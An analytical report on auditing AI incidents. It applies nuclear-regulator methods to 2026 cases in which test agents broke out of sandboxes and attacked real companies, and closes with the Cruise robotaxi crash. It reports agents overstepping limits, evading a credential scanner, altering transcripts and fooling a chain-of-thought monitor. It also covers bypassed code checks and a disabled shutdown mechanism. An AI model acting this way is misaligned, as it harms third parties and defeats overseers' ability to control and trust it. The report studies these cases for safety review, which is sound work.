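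Another way to estimate how many incidents were missed is to compare two independent searches. Suppose security alerts turn up 6 incidents, a transcript search turns up 10, and 4 are on both lists. The transcript search found 4 of the 6 incidents from the alerts. If it found the same two thirds of all incidents, its 10 suggest a true total of about 15. The two lists contain 12 different incidents, so about 3 remain unfound. This will be an underestimate if both searches miss the same well-hidden cases. Outsiders can sometimes supply a second list. For example, Transluce's *Incident Investigations* publishes examples of agent activity found on the public internet. But a lab can't match these to its own records when the model and its operator are unknown, as in one of the October 2026 entries.

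Changing a definition causes a different kind of error, because the count can rise even if the models' behavior stays the same. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes four further categories of behavior, including submitting a sensitive form on a real website and working around a fee or token to reach data. Anthropic considered these cases much less severe than the hacking incidents. Adding them to the earlier four would make the record appear to worsen suddenly in October. New reporting rules can have the same effect, and the White House now requires disclosure, according to Stan's *Anthropic says Claude sent a fake murder tip to police* (2026). When a definition changes, the reviewer should also apply the new one to the old logs, or publish both series.

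Secondhand counts add more confusion. *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026), an entry in the OECD's incident monitor, groups the breaches at three organizations under one heading and is dated September 1, although the breaches happened between April and July. IST's *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* (2026), a commentary from a security think tank, reports 17 unsanctioned actions in the AISI case, while AISI itself reports 19. A reviewer who counts database entries or press reports by date will get a different trend from one who counts the events themselves.

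The timing of a search can also create an apparent trend. OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face incident on July 21, 2026. Anthropic began its search two days later and published on July 30. AISI's report followed on August 4, the same day that Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) described another OpenAI case at Anthropic's testing partner. These disclosures all came within two weeks, but Anthropic's incidents went back to January. OpenAI's disclosure clearly prompted Anthropic's, while AISI's discovery came from its own security alert on July 28.

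A search that starts from an incident also inflates the rate. AISI's count could not have been zero, because an alert had already exposed misbehavior in its exercise. AISI is now auditing its past evaluations for similar behavior. If it found none in another 1,000 comparable runs, the rate would fall from 8.2% to 0.9%. Anthropic's figure doesn't have this bias, because another company's incident triggered its search, which could have found nothing. But a lab that finds nothing may not publish the result, so an average across published searches will probably be too high.

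The remedy is to search a random sample of logs on a fixed schedule, using the same definition each time, and to publish the result even when it is zero. A zero is informative if the sample is large enough. With no incidents in *n* independent runs, the upper 95% limit on the rate is about 3/*n*, because e^(−3) is roughly 0.05. To show that a fix had brought the rate below 2 per 100,000, a lab would need about 150,000 comparable runs without an incident, and a search reliable enough to have found one if it had occurred.

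## Checking whether the safety plan was carried out

A reviewer has to go through the safety plan one control at a time and compare what the lab meant to do with what it did, because an incident count can't show whether a monitor was on. Six questions, asked in this order, cover most of what can go wrong.

| Question | What "no" usually means | Unless |
|---|---|---|
| Did the plan specify the control? | Gap in the plan | A law or company policy required it (execution failure) |
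| Did its scope cover this activity? | Gap in the plan | Staff moved the activity out of scope without approval (execution failure) |
| Was it installed and switched on? | Execution failure | Someone with authority had approved the change (new plan) |
| Did it work as designed? | Execution failure | The forecast had allowed for faults at this rate (chance) |
| Did it raise an alarm? | Execution failure | Its designers had set it to ignore events like this (forecast error) |
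| Did someone act? | Execution failure | The plan gave nobody the job (gap in the plan) |

Harm caused by a gap in the plan counts as forecast error. If all six answers are yes and the harm still happened, the control was too weak or too slow, which is also forecast error unless the forecast allowed for an occasional miss.

The fourth question is the easiest to get wrong. A monitor that crashes on long files isn't working as designed, but one that reads every action and misses half the harmful ones may just be weaker than the team assumed.

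The first two answers should come from the version of the plan in force before the incident, since someone may have revised the plan afterward. Configuration histories can show whether a control was on, and testing the control with a known bad action shows whether it works. Alert queues and work tickets can usually settle the last two questions. An empty alert queue proves little unless the monitor also logs a regular "still running" signal.

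The reviewer should answer the remaining questions even after the first "no", because there may be more than one failure. Suppose the monitor covered only coding tasks, the harm came from web browsing, and an engineer had also left the monitor off. Extending the monitor's scope alone would not have prevented the harm.

### The nuclear regulator's test

AI developers have no common rule for deciding whether somebody should have prevented a failure, but nuclear inspectors do. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which oversees American reactors, calls such a failure a "performance deficiency". Under the NRC's *Issue Screening Directions* (2026), an inspector must answer yes to two questions:

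1. Did the problem result from the licensee, the company that runs the reactor, failing to meet a requirement or standard?
2. Was the cause "reasonably within the licensee's ability to foresee and correct", and should the company have prevented the problem?

The standard can be one the company set for itself. Missing an industry standard counts only if the company intended to meet it. Inspectors may assume it did if the standard appears in the company's procedures. A similar rule would be useful for AI, where developers have written many of the standards. A lab that publishes a safety framework and then departs from it would fail the first question even if no law applied.

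An execution failure is a performance deficiency only if the lab could reasonably have found the cause beforehand. If a monitor stops because of a hidden fault in a supplier's chip, the lab has departed from its plan, but no reasonable check would have found the fault. A reviewer should record an execution failure but not a performance deficiency.

A wrong forecast can be a deficiency if a rule requires the forecast, but it isn't one by itself. For example, reactor operators have to assess the risk of maintenance work. The NRC's *Initial Characterization of Performance Deficiencies* (2026) directs inspectors to a separate procedure when a deficiency involves that assessment.

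The same document includes an optional summary sheet that AI reviewers could copy almost unchanged. The inspector first describes the deficiency by naming the requirement that the company didn't meet and explaining why the company could have foreseen the problem. The inspector then describes the faulty equipment or program, without hypotheticals, and explains how the deficiency led to that fault. The deficiency should be the direct cause, so "weak safety culture" doesn't qualify, although inspectors can record an organizational weakness separately. An AI reviewer might write, "Nobody tested the sandbox before the May 3 run, although the lab's procedure required it."

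Inspectors first establish that there was a deficiency, then decide how serious it is. The NRC added numerical thresholds and screening questions in May to make the second step more consistent, according to the law firm Morgan Lewis' summary, *NRC Calibrates Performance Deficiency Screening Under the Reactor Oversight Process* (2026). Minor deficiencies don't become inspection findings. The rest receive a color, from green for the least serious through white and yellow to red for the most serious.

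### Dangerous events without a deficiency

A regulator that looked only for deficiencies would miss dangerous events that were nobody's fault. The NRC therefore also runs the Accident Sequence Precursor program, which estimates how close an event came to damaging a reactor core, whatever the cause. The analysis includes all the anomalies present at the time, even equipment out of service for planned maintenance (NRC, *Accident Sequence Precursor Program Summary Description*, 2024).

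When equipment was faulty or missing, analysts calculate how much this raised the probability of core damage while the problem lasted. The event is a precursor if the increase was at least one in a million, according to the NRC's *Accident Sequence Precursor (ASP) Program*. For an event such as a reactor shutdown, analysts calculate the probability of core damage given that the event happened, and the threshold is one in a million or higher, depending on the plant.

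Travers (2002), in *Response to Staff Requirements Memorandum SRM-M020319*, gave the example of a natural event that cuts off a plant's outside power for a long time. The precursor program would count the event, probably putting the chance of core damage at around one in 10,000, but the inspection process would screen it out if the company had done nothing wrong.

*Accident Sequence Precursor Program 2024 Annual Report* (Hunter, 2025) describes a generator failure at the Sequoyah plant in Tennessee that illustrates both methods. The NRC at first treated the failure as a possible finding more serious than green. After reviewing the company's evaluation, it decided there had been no performance deficiency. The company had committed a minor violation in its maintenance instructions, but the NRC couldn't directly attribute the failure to it. A separate precursor analysis still found that the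 failure had raised the probability of core damage by 10 in a million at one reactor and 5 in a million at the other, so it counted as a precursor at both.

Of the 74 precursors from 2015 to 2024, 51% came from inspection findings more serious than green, so a list of those findings would have omitted about half the precursors. Some of the others may also have involved a deficiency, since analysts do a separate calculation when an event interrupts normal operation or when faults overlap. An AI lab could likewise keep one list of departures from its plan and another of events that nearly caused serious harm. An event that appears only on the second list is a reason to doubt the forecast.

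The precursor program also analyzes simultaneous faults together, whereas the inspection process, as Travers described it, usually assessed them separately unless they shared a cause. Suppose a lab's monitor was off for one week of a 13-week quarter, its sandbox was open for one week, and harm requires both faults. If both faults occurred in the same week, every run that week was exposed to both; otherwise, no run was. A reviewer who assesses each fault assuming the other control was working will call both harmless in either case.

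### Anthropic's disclosure of July 30, 2026

The hacking tests in which Claude models reached real companies' systems are a good case for the audit because several controls were involved. Irregular, an outside company, had built the test environments. Anthropic attributed the open internet connection to a misunderstanding between the two companies, and neither knew about it until Anthropic's review in July. The audit gives different answers for different controls:

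| Control | Audit result | Classification |
|---|---|---|
| Isolation from the internet | Anthropic expected it, but it wasn't in place | Execution failure |
| Check of the isolation before a test | No established process | Gap in the plan |
| Limits in the prompt on where to search | None | Gap in the plan |
| Live monitoring | On some high-risk tests, but not these | Gap in the plan |
| Review of transcripts afterward | A sample only, with no alarm before July | Unclear |
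| Cyber safeguards of the released models | Off, as planned | Plan followed |
| Safety training | In place, but didn't reliably stop the models | Forecast error |

It is unclear whether the transcript review failed because of the plan or its execution. The sample may have left out the affected runs, which would be a gap in the plan. If the sample included them, the reviewers missed what they contained, which would be an execution failure.

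The word "misunderstanding" leaves open how the isolation failed. If Anthropic had asked in writing for a sealed environment, somebody failed to deliver one. If each company thought the other was responsible for sealing it, the requirement may never have reached the people who configured the machines. Either way, Anthropic's plan wasn't followed, but the first case calls for better checking and the second for a clearer agreement. Anthropic has since asked partners who test its unreleased models with reduced safeguards to verify the configuration before every evaluation.

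The isolation failure probably meets the NRC's test. Anthropic set itself a standard by telling the models they had no internet access, and somebody could have checked whether that was true. But the new checks aren't evidence that Anthropic should have foreseen the problem, because it introduced them after the incidents.

Anthropic's beliefs about the models are harder to assess. In July, Anthropic judged that the incidents were closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, since the prompt had given the models some reason to treat whatever they found as part of the exercise. Anthropic later decided that it had overstated its claims about what the models believed, which were based only on what the models had said they believed.

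The later assessment used resampling, which means restarting a model from a point in the original transcript, sometimes with altered evidence, to see whether it behaves differently. When given clearer signs that the internet was real, Claude Mythos 5 acknowledged a greater possibility of harm but usually continued its attack, stopping only when the evidence was unambiguous. Claude Opus 4.7 had recognized that its target was a real company but assumed the company was part of the exercise. When the researchers added hints that nobody had authorized the attack, it went ahead much less often.

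The third model, an internal research model, had stopped on its own after identifying its target as real. In July, Anthropic was cautiously optimistic about this. But when researchers resampled the transcript, the model continued its attack in most reruns, so it may have stopped by luck.

Anthropic's earlier system cards had reported milder cases, but its audits before release gave no warning of anything this serious. Anthropic had never tested models on a hacking exercise that mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality and could not be solved within its scope. Failing to anticipate how the models would behave is a forecast error, whether or not anyone sealed the sandbox.

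Anthropic believes that isolation would have prevented the incidents. They also would not have happened if the models had left real systems alone. Because the harm required both faults, all of it is attributed to their interaction. The usual method corrects the forecast first, which attributes all four incidents to execution failure. A review that reported only this result would omit the mistaken belief about the models.

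### The UK AI Security Institute's report of August 4, 2026

In the British case, the audit of internet isolation ends at the first question, because AISI had left the connection open on purpose so that agents could download tools. It used finer network controls in all its other evaluations. AISI had judged the risk acceptable for earlier models and, by its own account, didn't revisit that judgment quickly enough as models improved. The judgment may have been right for the earlier models, but AISI was wrong to keep relying on it for Mythos 5 and the other new models.

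AISI had no monitor built to watch the evaluation as it ran. On July 28, its general security monitoring flagged unusual data leaving a test system. Staff began reviewing the agent's activity within minutes and had stopped every run within an hour, so the last two answers are yes. But the unsanctioned behavior had started on July 25, and the plan had provided nothing that would raise an alarm sooner.

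There was also a clear execution failure. In several runs, a misconfigured prompt led the agent to believe it couldn't solve the task without exceeding the intended scope. AISI thinks this contributed to the behavior but doesn't fully explain it, because some agents also exceeded the scope with the correct instructions. A reviewer could estimate the prompt's effect by comparing how often agents misbehaved with the correct and incorrect prompts, provided the models and tasks were similar.

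AISI's sandboxing guidelines recommend fitting the sandbox's configuration to the design of the evaluation. If AISI meant the guidelines to bind its own tests, an inspector using the NRC's rules could treat the open connection as a failure to meet a self-imposed standard, and the case would look more like an execution failure than an outdated forecast. If the guidelines were only advice, the case remains a forecast error.

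### OpenAI's long-horizon incidents

A forecast error can also lead reviewers to miss a requirement that the system broke. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (July 20, 2026) describes the internal use of a model built to work autonomously for very long periods. In one case, OpenAI's staff told the model to post its results only to Slack, but the instructions for the public benchmark it was working on were to submit results to a public code repository. The model spent an hour finding a weakness in its sandbox and then submitted its results to the repository.

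In another case, the model tried to recover other systems' private solutions to a problem. A scanner blocked its first attempt because it contained a credential, so the model disguised the credential. This counts as forecast error, because the scanner worked as designed on the first attempt but its designers hadn't allowed for a model that would keep trying. The blocked attempt was also a near miss, and a plan that called for pausing the session then might have prevented the next attempt. OpenAI has since added a monitor that follows the whole session and can pause it.

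OpenAI described these as novel failures that its existing evaluations hadn't captured. That may well be true, but it makes the first case sound purely like a forecasting problem. OpenAI's Model Spec, its published rules for how its models should behave, already required models to put an explicit instruction from the person in charge above instructions found in the task material, and to ask when unsure before doing something irreversible. OpenAI's report on the incidents doesn't mention the Model Spec.

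Tracing the failure to a specific rule would help reviewers choose the remedy. OpenAI found that its models were worse at remembering instructions during long sessions, and trained this model to do better. That should help if the model had forgotten about Slack, but it wouldn't be enough if the model had remembered both instructions and prioritized the wrong one.

Another question is whether anyone had tested the rule. OpenAI's public test suite for the Model Spec has 47 prompts for the general rule about whose instructions come first, but none for the harder clause about users implicitly delegating authority to outside material, or for asking before an irreversible action. OpenAI says it also tests agents internally, so its actual coverage may be better. Still, an inspector asking whether the failure was foreseeable would want to know why OpenAI left the contested cases out of its public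 tests.

When a model disobeys a rule, the incident fits the definitions of both faults. It is an execution failure by the system because the model departed from a standard that bound it, and a forecast error because the lab wrongly expected it to obey. To avoid counting the same harm twice, the reviewer should classify it as a forecast error, as with the unexpected attempts by the hypothetical coding agents. A lab can promise to train and test a model, but whether the model will then obey is always partly a forecast. The audit should still record the broken rule.

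### When one cause leads to another

A control may be missing because of a bad forecast, so the reviewer should check whether a requirement in force at the time called for it. If one did, leaving the control out was an execution failure, whatever anyone believed about the risk. If nothing required the control and the lab left it out because it thought the risk was low, the gap came from a forecast error.

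Suppose the second hypothetical lab, whose agent made 80 harmful attempts instead of the expected 10, had kept its first monitor on throughout. Eight harmful actions would have got through, or two with a second monitor. Now suppose company policy requires the second monitor whenever the forecast exceeds five harmful actions a quarter, and the lab didn't install one. The same six extra harmful actions can have three explanations:

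| Forecast | What happened | Classification |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The team did every evaluation the policy required, and the results were misleading | Forecast error that produced a gap |
| 8 | The team ignored the policy | Execution failure |
| 1 | The team skipped a required evaluation that would have raised the forecast to 8 | Execution failure that produced a forecast error |

In the last row, carrying out the plan would have meant doing the evaluation, raising the forecast and installing the second monitor. The six actions therefore count as execution failure, even though the immediate reason for the missing monitor was a low forecast. The lab should find out why the team skipped the evaluation, because correcting the forecast alone won't prevent a repeat.

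A drawback of this rule is that a lab with few requirements can have few execution failures. The NRC partly addresses this problem by instructing inspectors to tell management about any possible danger that no requirement or accepted standard covers. Management can then consider whether the agency needs to impose a new requirement. A reviewer of an AI incident can likewise list the controls that a plan should have included, without claiming that anyone was obliged to use them.

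A new rule can also change how a missing control is classified. Before July, Anthropic had no live monitoring on the affected tests. Anthropic acknowledged that a test containing only fictional companies may appear low-risk. If that was why the monitoring was missing, the gap was due to a forecast error. Anthropic now asks partners to commit to continuous monitoring when they test its unreleased models with reduced cyber safeguards. If a partner commits to this and then runs such a test without monitoring, that will be an execution failure.

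## Testing whether the plan would have worked if followed

An audit can establish that a monitor was off, but the monitor might have missed the harmful action anyway. The reviewer therefore has to ask whether the harm would still have occurred if the lab had carried out its safety plan. If so, the plan was inadequate or the forecast behind it was wrong; otherwise, the lab's failure to carry out the plan allowed the harm.

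Reviewers can usually give only a probability that the plan would have worked. Suppose a reviewer recreates an incident many times, and harm follows in 80% of runs with the monitor off and 20% with it on. If the monitor never causes harm itself, switching it on prevents harm in three quarters of the runs that would otherwise have been harmful ((0.80 − 0.20) / 0.80), so there is roughly a 75% chance that it would have prevented the real incident.

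The reviewer must test the plan in force at the time of the incident. Testing a safeguard the lab added later can show whether a better plan would have worked, which helps in choosing a remedy. But it can't show that anyone failed to follow the old plan.

### When either fault was enough

Asking whether the plan would have worked if followed can mislead reviewers when either of two faults alone was enough to cause the harm. Suppose a lab's plan requires an engineer to close a network port, and the engineer leaves it open. The plan also lets agents install software from an internal package server, which the lab wrongly believes is secure. An agent escapes through the port, but it would have escaped through the server if the port had been closed.

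| | Server secure, as forecast | Server insecure, as it was |
|---|---|---|
| Port closed, as planned | No escape | Escape |
| Port open, as it was | Escape | Escape |

Correcting either fault alone still leaves an escape, so a reviewer who tests them one at a time may conclude that neither mattered. Each fault adds one escape by itself and the two together also add one, which makes the interaction 1 − 1 − 1 = −1. (The second hypothetical lab had a positive interaction of 28, because most of its harm needed both faults.)

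This escape counts as forecast error, since it would have happened even if the engineer had followed the plan. But securing the server without closing the port would still leave a way out. The reviewer should therefore run a test with both faults corrected, which would also reveal any third way out.

### Replaying a safeguard on recorded transcripts

The cheapest test is to run the planned safeguard on a record of the incident.

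1. Take the version of the safeguard that the plan called for, with its settings at the time.
2. Feed it the transcript one action at a time, so that it can't use later events.
3. Compare the time of its first alert with the time of the harm.
4. Run it on ordinary transcripts as well, to count false alarms.

Replaying safeguards on a recorded incident tests only detection, because the agent's actions are fixed. Anthropic did this with several safeguards on three of the four incidents in which Claude models attacked real systems during hacking tests. The classifiers that protect its released models flagged more than 40% of the turns in each transcript, and a single flag is enough to end a session. But they also reacted to the opening instructions, which described a hacking exercise. Anthropic doesn't use these classifiers in hacking tests because they would flag too much, so this result is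 more relevant to ordinary use than to the tests.

A monitor that reads transcripts afterward did worse. It flagged only about 1% of Claude Mythos 5's actions and would probably have missed the incident, which was the most serious of the three. Mythos 5 had written in its chain of thought that the internet was simulated, which led the monitor to conclude that no real harm was occurring. When Anthropic removed the chain of thought, the monitor flagged about 50% of the actions. A reviewer who had only confirmed that this monitor was on would have overestimated its effectiveness.

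Anthropic also tested the classifier from its coding product's "auto mode", which blocks individual actions and lets the agent continue. The classifier would have denied 66% of Mythos 5's actions and 55% of Claude Opus 4.7's. A replay can't show what an agent would have done after being blocked. In a few follow-up runs that continued from a block, Mythos 5 often tried to get around the block, while Opus 4.7 generally gave up attacking the real company.

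### Re-running the model with the intended safeguards

To include the model's reaction, the reviewer has to rebuild the environment and run the model again. One set of runs keeps the original faults, to check that the incident recurs at all. A second set keeps the same faults and adds only the planned safeguard. The difference between the two incident rates measures the safeguard's effect on the model's behavior.

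Resampling from a point inside the original transcript takes fewer resources. When Anthropic resampled Opus 4.7 this way, the model interacted with the real company's website in about 69% of reruns. This fell to 23% when the site's output included a notice that access was not permitted, and to zero when an operator's message prohibited access.

Mythos 5 stopped at once in 90% of reruns when a reminder about which systems were in scope was the last thing it had read, but in only 40% when three of its own turns came after the reminder. This is a reason to doubt that a line in the opening prompt would have kept working throughout a session of almost 1,900 actions. But these reruns began when the model was already pursuing a harmful course, and a limit stated at the outset might have kept it from starting.

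Sometimes reviewers can almost settle this question from the original record. In the January incident, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 accidentally made its target unreachable and tried to abort the task, but the abort command failed because of a misconfiguration. The model tried to abort seven more times during the session, in which it also broke into a third party's machine. If the first attempt had worked, the session would presumably have ended before the break-in, so the break-in very probably would not have happened without this execution failure.

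### Retraining without the suspect data

A safeguard may fail because training taught the model a habit the lab didn't expect. To test this, researchers start from a checkpoint, a copy of the model saved partway through training. They continue training it twice, once with the suspect data and once without, then give both resulting models the same tests. Any consistent difference between the two is the effect of that data. If the lab's plan required staff to remove such data and they didn't, the effect is an execution failure. Otherwise, the lab misjudged what its training would produce, which is a forecast error.

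Anthropic ran the reverse experiment, adding data it thought would help. It trained a checkpoint of Mythos 5 on a broader set of alignment exercises. One kind of exercise gives the model an impossible task and rewards it only for accepting failure. The resulting model averaged about 2.8 for biased reasoning on a scale from 1 to 10, where 10 is worst, compared with 4.1 for the released Mythos 5.

Anthropic had left early versions of these exercises out of Mythos 5's final training, partly because of weak evidence that they made the model lazy. It now calls that decision a mistake. Its staff carried it out as intended, so the mistake was a forecast error. The experiment doesn't measure the decision's exact effect, because the copy's exercises were not the ones Anthropic had left out.

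Researchers can also add the data they suspect of causing harm to a model's training. Anthropic trained a variant of Claude Opus 4.8 on tasks that encourage reward hacking, and the variant attacked a simulated Hugging Face in 38% of runs. Eight production models never did. This shows that such training can produce this kind of attack, but doesn't prove it caused the real one. OpenAI's evidence is that its own model probed its surroundings more often as one training run progressed, and sometimes earned rewards for it. Retraining the model without the suspect tasks would be a stronger test.

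Removing suspected causes one at a time can still fail to identify what went wrong. Ezell and colleagues cite an April 2025 OpenAI update that made GPT-4o excessively flattering. OpenAI thought the problem might have come from a combination of several changes that had each looked beneficial on their own.

### What OpenAI's results show

In July 2026, agents in an OpenAI hacking test reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) gives the results of both a replay and a re-run. If the chain-of-thought monitor that OpenAI was using by August had been running, it would have alerted security staff more than a day before the breach. And in an evaluation that OpenAI built afterward, the model's tendency to compromise infrastructure could fall by a factor of more than 100 when it ran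 with the production harness and system prompt. (The harness is the code that connects a model to its tools, and the system prompt contains its standing instructions.)

Neither safeguard was part of the plan for this test. OpenAI had turned off some protections to measure the models' full hacking ability, and it hadn't extended its chain-of-thought monitors to these evaluations. The results therefore compare the July plan with a better one, which makes them evidence of a gap in the plan rather than of staff failing to follow it.

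The monitor may also have benefited from hindsight. While reviewing old transcripts, OpenAI improved its monitor's ability to recognize the kinds of behavior seen in the incident. It doesn't say whether the monitor behind the "more than a day" figure included those improvements. If it did, the replay tested the monitor on behavior it had already been improved to recognize. A fairer test would use the monitor as it stood in early July, or try the August version on incidents its developers hadn't studied.

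The false alarm rate also matters. If a monitor wrongly flags one agent in 1,000 and a lab launches 30,000 agents, staff will receive about 30 false alarms. They will probably receive more in a hacking test, where permitted actions look like attacks.

An alert helps only if someone acts on it:

P(harm prevented) = P(alert in time) × P(staff stop the run | alert in time).

If a replay shows that the monitor would flag 95% of harmful runs but staff would stop only half of those flagged, the monitor prevents the harm about 48% of the time. For example, a security tool at OpenAI flagged suspicious activity on June 27, and responders traced it to agents in the same kind of hacking test. According to OpenAI, on-call staff advised that stopping the run was unnecessary. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes this as one of several warnings that OpenAI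 missed or failed to act on.

Responders might have found a chain-of-thought alert more persuasive, since some agents wrote plainly that they were attacking an outside company. OpenAI has also introduced a rule that after the most severe alerts, responders should pause the activity unless they can confirm within 30 minutes that the alert is false. A day's warning would be ample under that rule, but without it a reviewer can't assume that the alert would have prevented the breach.

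"More than a day" also applies only to Hugging Face. According to OpenAI's timeline, the agents first ran code in a system belonging to a customer of Modal, a cloud company, about 44 hours before they first extracted secrets from Hugging Face. An alert 30 hours before the Hugging Face breach would have come too late for that customer. A replay should therefore compare the time of the alert with the time of each harm.

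OpenAI describes the hundredfold reduction as the result of preliminary experiments and says only that the rate "can" fall that far. Its effect on an incident also depends on the number of agents. Suppose 500 agents would each have compromised infrastructure on their own. A hundredfold reduction would leave five on average, with a less than 1% chance (e^(−5)) of leaving none. In the real incident, the agents also recruited one another through a shared message board. A much smaller group might never have organized the attack, or one agent might have found the way out and told the rest.

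*OpenAI offers straight laced postmortem*, a critical commentary, accepts that reasonable monitoring would have caught the activity, but objects to OpenAI describing such measures as reducing misalignment when they may only suppress its symptoms. Suppressing the symptoms would have been enough to prevent this breach, but it is weaker evidence that monitoring would work on a future model that tries to evade it. In October, METR announced that one of its employees and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety group, had spent three weeks attacking OpenAI's internal monitoring system and found new vulnerabilities.

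### Misalignment or mistake

Whether a safeguard would have worked can depend on why the model acted. *If we had a misalignment warning shot*, an essay on what it calls model forensics, gives the example of a model that deletes the code monitoring it. If the model did this out of confusion, perhaps while trying to speed up the program, a simple filter that asks a user to approve deletions should be enough, but a model that meant to escape oversight would find a way around the filter. The essay classifies a bad action as misalignment if the model knew it was violating the user's intent, and as a mistake if it didn't realize it was causing harm.

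The essay lists ten cases in which worrying behavior turned out to have a more benign explanation. In one, models working on math problems disabled a mechanism that would have shut them down, even when told not to. The behavior, which looked like self-preservation, disappeared when researchers made clear that allowing the shutdown took priority over finishing the problems. In another, Claude Opus 4.5 invented web search results after researchers planted false, defamatory material about Anthropic in the real ones. The model had apparently taken the material for a prompt injection, which it had been trained to ignore.

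Model forensics compares explanations by testing predictions on which they differ. The essay describes a coding task in which a check required Kimi K2 Thinking to fix a long list of existing errors before saving its work. The model bypassed the check in 13% of runs. If it had believed that the errors should stay, it should sometimes have said so when asked about the situation in the third person, but it never did. It did cheat less as the list got shorter, as expected if it was avoiding effort.

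The researchers then let the model choose how closely someone would review its work. A model hiding its conduct should have preferred a narrow review after cheating, but they found no such pattern. They concluded that the model was lazy and that they had no substantial evidence of anything more adversarial, but they warned that they could easily be wrong. The model might have recognized the test or failed to understand it.

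If a lab expected its agent to leave the monitoring code alone and the agent deleted it, the forecast was wrong even if the agent was only confused. The agent's motive does affect how far the reviewer can trust a replay, because a replay assumes that the agent would not have found a way around the safeguard. That assumption is more reasonable for a confused agent than for one determined to continue.

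### The evidence an investigator needs

A week after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face breach, METR published a framework for outside investigations. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* describes the framework's two groups of questions.

One group of questions covers the misbehavior itself: which models were involved, under what conditions, which safeguards were active, and how the agents' reasoning changed. Investigators should also find out whether agents deceived people or colluded, and whether they would have done something worse in other circumstances. The other group covers causes: whether particular training runs reinforced the behavior, whether it emerged suddenly, and whether the developer's planned fixes would reliably address those causes.

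METR asks for much the same access as the three tests require. A replay needs complete transcripts, and a re-run needs the models themselves and an environment in which to reproduce the behavior. To trace the behavior to training, investigators need to search the training data with classifiers and, ideally, have the developer retrain a model without parts of that data. METR also asks for interviews with staff, which may be the only way to learn whether anyone would have acted on an alert. It acknowledges that a full investigation could take weeks or months.

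The investigation by Wijk and colleagues covered only part of this list. They worked at OpenAI for six days, under an agreement that excluded the training causes and the effectiveness of safeguards. The replay and re-run results therefore come only from OpenAI's own account.

Ezell and colleagues proposed similar requirements in 2025. They ask for activity logs, documentation of the system and access to it, and information about the tools the agent used. Incident reports based on public information usually lack the chain of thought and the browsing history, so the paper separates what a report should include from what developers should keep and give to investigators on request.

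Reviewers can easily overlook information about tools. In one of the paper's examples, a customer service agent normally looks up a person's past orders but gives generic advice when the order system limits its requests. A reviewer who reruns the agent while the order system is responding normally won't reproduce the failure. The essay on model forensics adds that labs need to save copies of the agent's files along with the transcript. Even then, if the agent used live websites that have since changed, investigators may have to simulate the sites' responses with another model.

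### Why the tests can mislead

Models don't behave the same way every time. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) covers the British test in which Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions in 21% of runs. If a reviewer added a useless safeguard to that test and ran it three times, the reviewer would have a 49% chance of seeing no unsanctioned action (0.79³). Thirteen runs would bring that chance below 5%. Confirming a hundredfold reduction, to 0.21%, would take about 1,400 clean runs by the same 5% standard.

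The original run may have been unusual. Anthropic's internal research model stopped its own attack in the real incident, but it stopped within ten actions in only 5.5% of reruns.

A model may also recognize that it is in a test. UK AISI gave models transcripts in which sabotage had already begun, to see whether they would continue it. Claude Mythos Preview did so 7% of the time and Claude Opus 4.7 never did. But *AI safety at the frontier*, a digest of research papers, notes that when asked, every model identified all of these transcripts as tests. A model restarted in the middle of an incident could also recognize the test. Scenarios that start from the beginning may be more convincing. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, 2026) describes some that no tested model could reliably distinguish from real use.

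A model that recognizes it is being tested can bias the result in either direction. It might behave well because it suspects someone is watching. But in Anthropic's simulated hacking exercise, models did severe harm only when they believed some part of the situation was fake. Comparing runs with and without the safeguard reduces this problem, as long as the safeguard doesn't reveal the test.

Sometimes the model isn't available for testing. Wijk and colleagues couldn't query the internal model behind most of the Hugging Face attack, and OpenAI told them its own researchers couldn't either. OpenAI doesn't name the model it used to measure the hundredfold reduction, so it may not have been this one. Testing a substitute model can give the wrong answer. When Anthropic restarted several models from the point where its research model had begun to attack neighboring systems, Claude Opus 4.6 refused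 to continue in about 85% of samples, while the research model almost never refused.

The records may be unreliable too. Wijk and colleagues found that about 7% of the transcripts they evaluated had been altered in places by agents. The alterations they noticed were small, obvious tests, but the investigators couldn't rule out subtler ones. Most of the transcripts were also missing a small amount of activity. The investigators had far too much material to read, so they relied heavily on AI agents that made errors, some of which went unnoticed for a while. Those agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, a model that had taken part in the attack.

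OpenAI reported that none of the alteration attempts it observed affected the logs that its graders and monitors read. This is hard to reconcile with the 7% figure unless the investigators received a different record from the one the monitors use. If a replay uses an altered transcript, the monitor being tested is responding partly to events that never happened. Where possible, a reviewer should check the transcript against records that the agents couldn't reach, such as network logs held elsewhere or the victim's server logs.

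## Published postmortems of deployed AI products

Most of the incidents discussed so far happened during tests. When a product in public use goes wrong, it harms customers and bystanders, and the maker may publish a postmortem partly to win back their trust. In most of these cases, a reviewer has to infer the maker's forecast from the tests it relied on.

### The Cruise robotaxi collision

Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, ran driverless taxis in San Francisco. On October 2, 2023, a human driver hit a pedestrian and knocked her into the path of a Cruise car in the next lane. The car hit her at 18.6 miles per hour, ran over her and stopped. About a twentieth of a second later it began to pull over, dragging her roughly 20 feet.

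Cruise hired Exponent, an engineering consultancy, to find the technical cause. According to Cruise's summary of the findings, the car mistook the collision for a side impact, so it pulled over instead of making an emergency stop. A map error contributed, because the car didn't recognize that it was already in the outermost lane.

In *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, Koopman (2024) reconstructed the event from Exponent's partly redacted report. At the moment of impact, the car's body blocked much of its laser sensors' view of the pedestrian. A side camera showed her legs throughout, and the software briefly detected them but didn't identify them. The car stopped early only because her legs made a wheel slip. Otherwise it might have dragged her up to 100 feet.

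Exponent identified no hardware or software failure. The software apparently worked as Cruise's engineers had designed it, but they had wrongly expected it to tell collisions apart well enough to choose a safe response. The dragging was therefore mainly forecast error. Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2023) calls the fault a defect, which is consistent with forecast error because a design can be defective even if engineers build it as planned.

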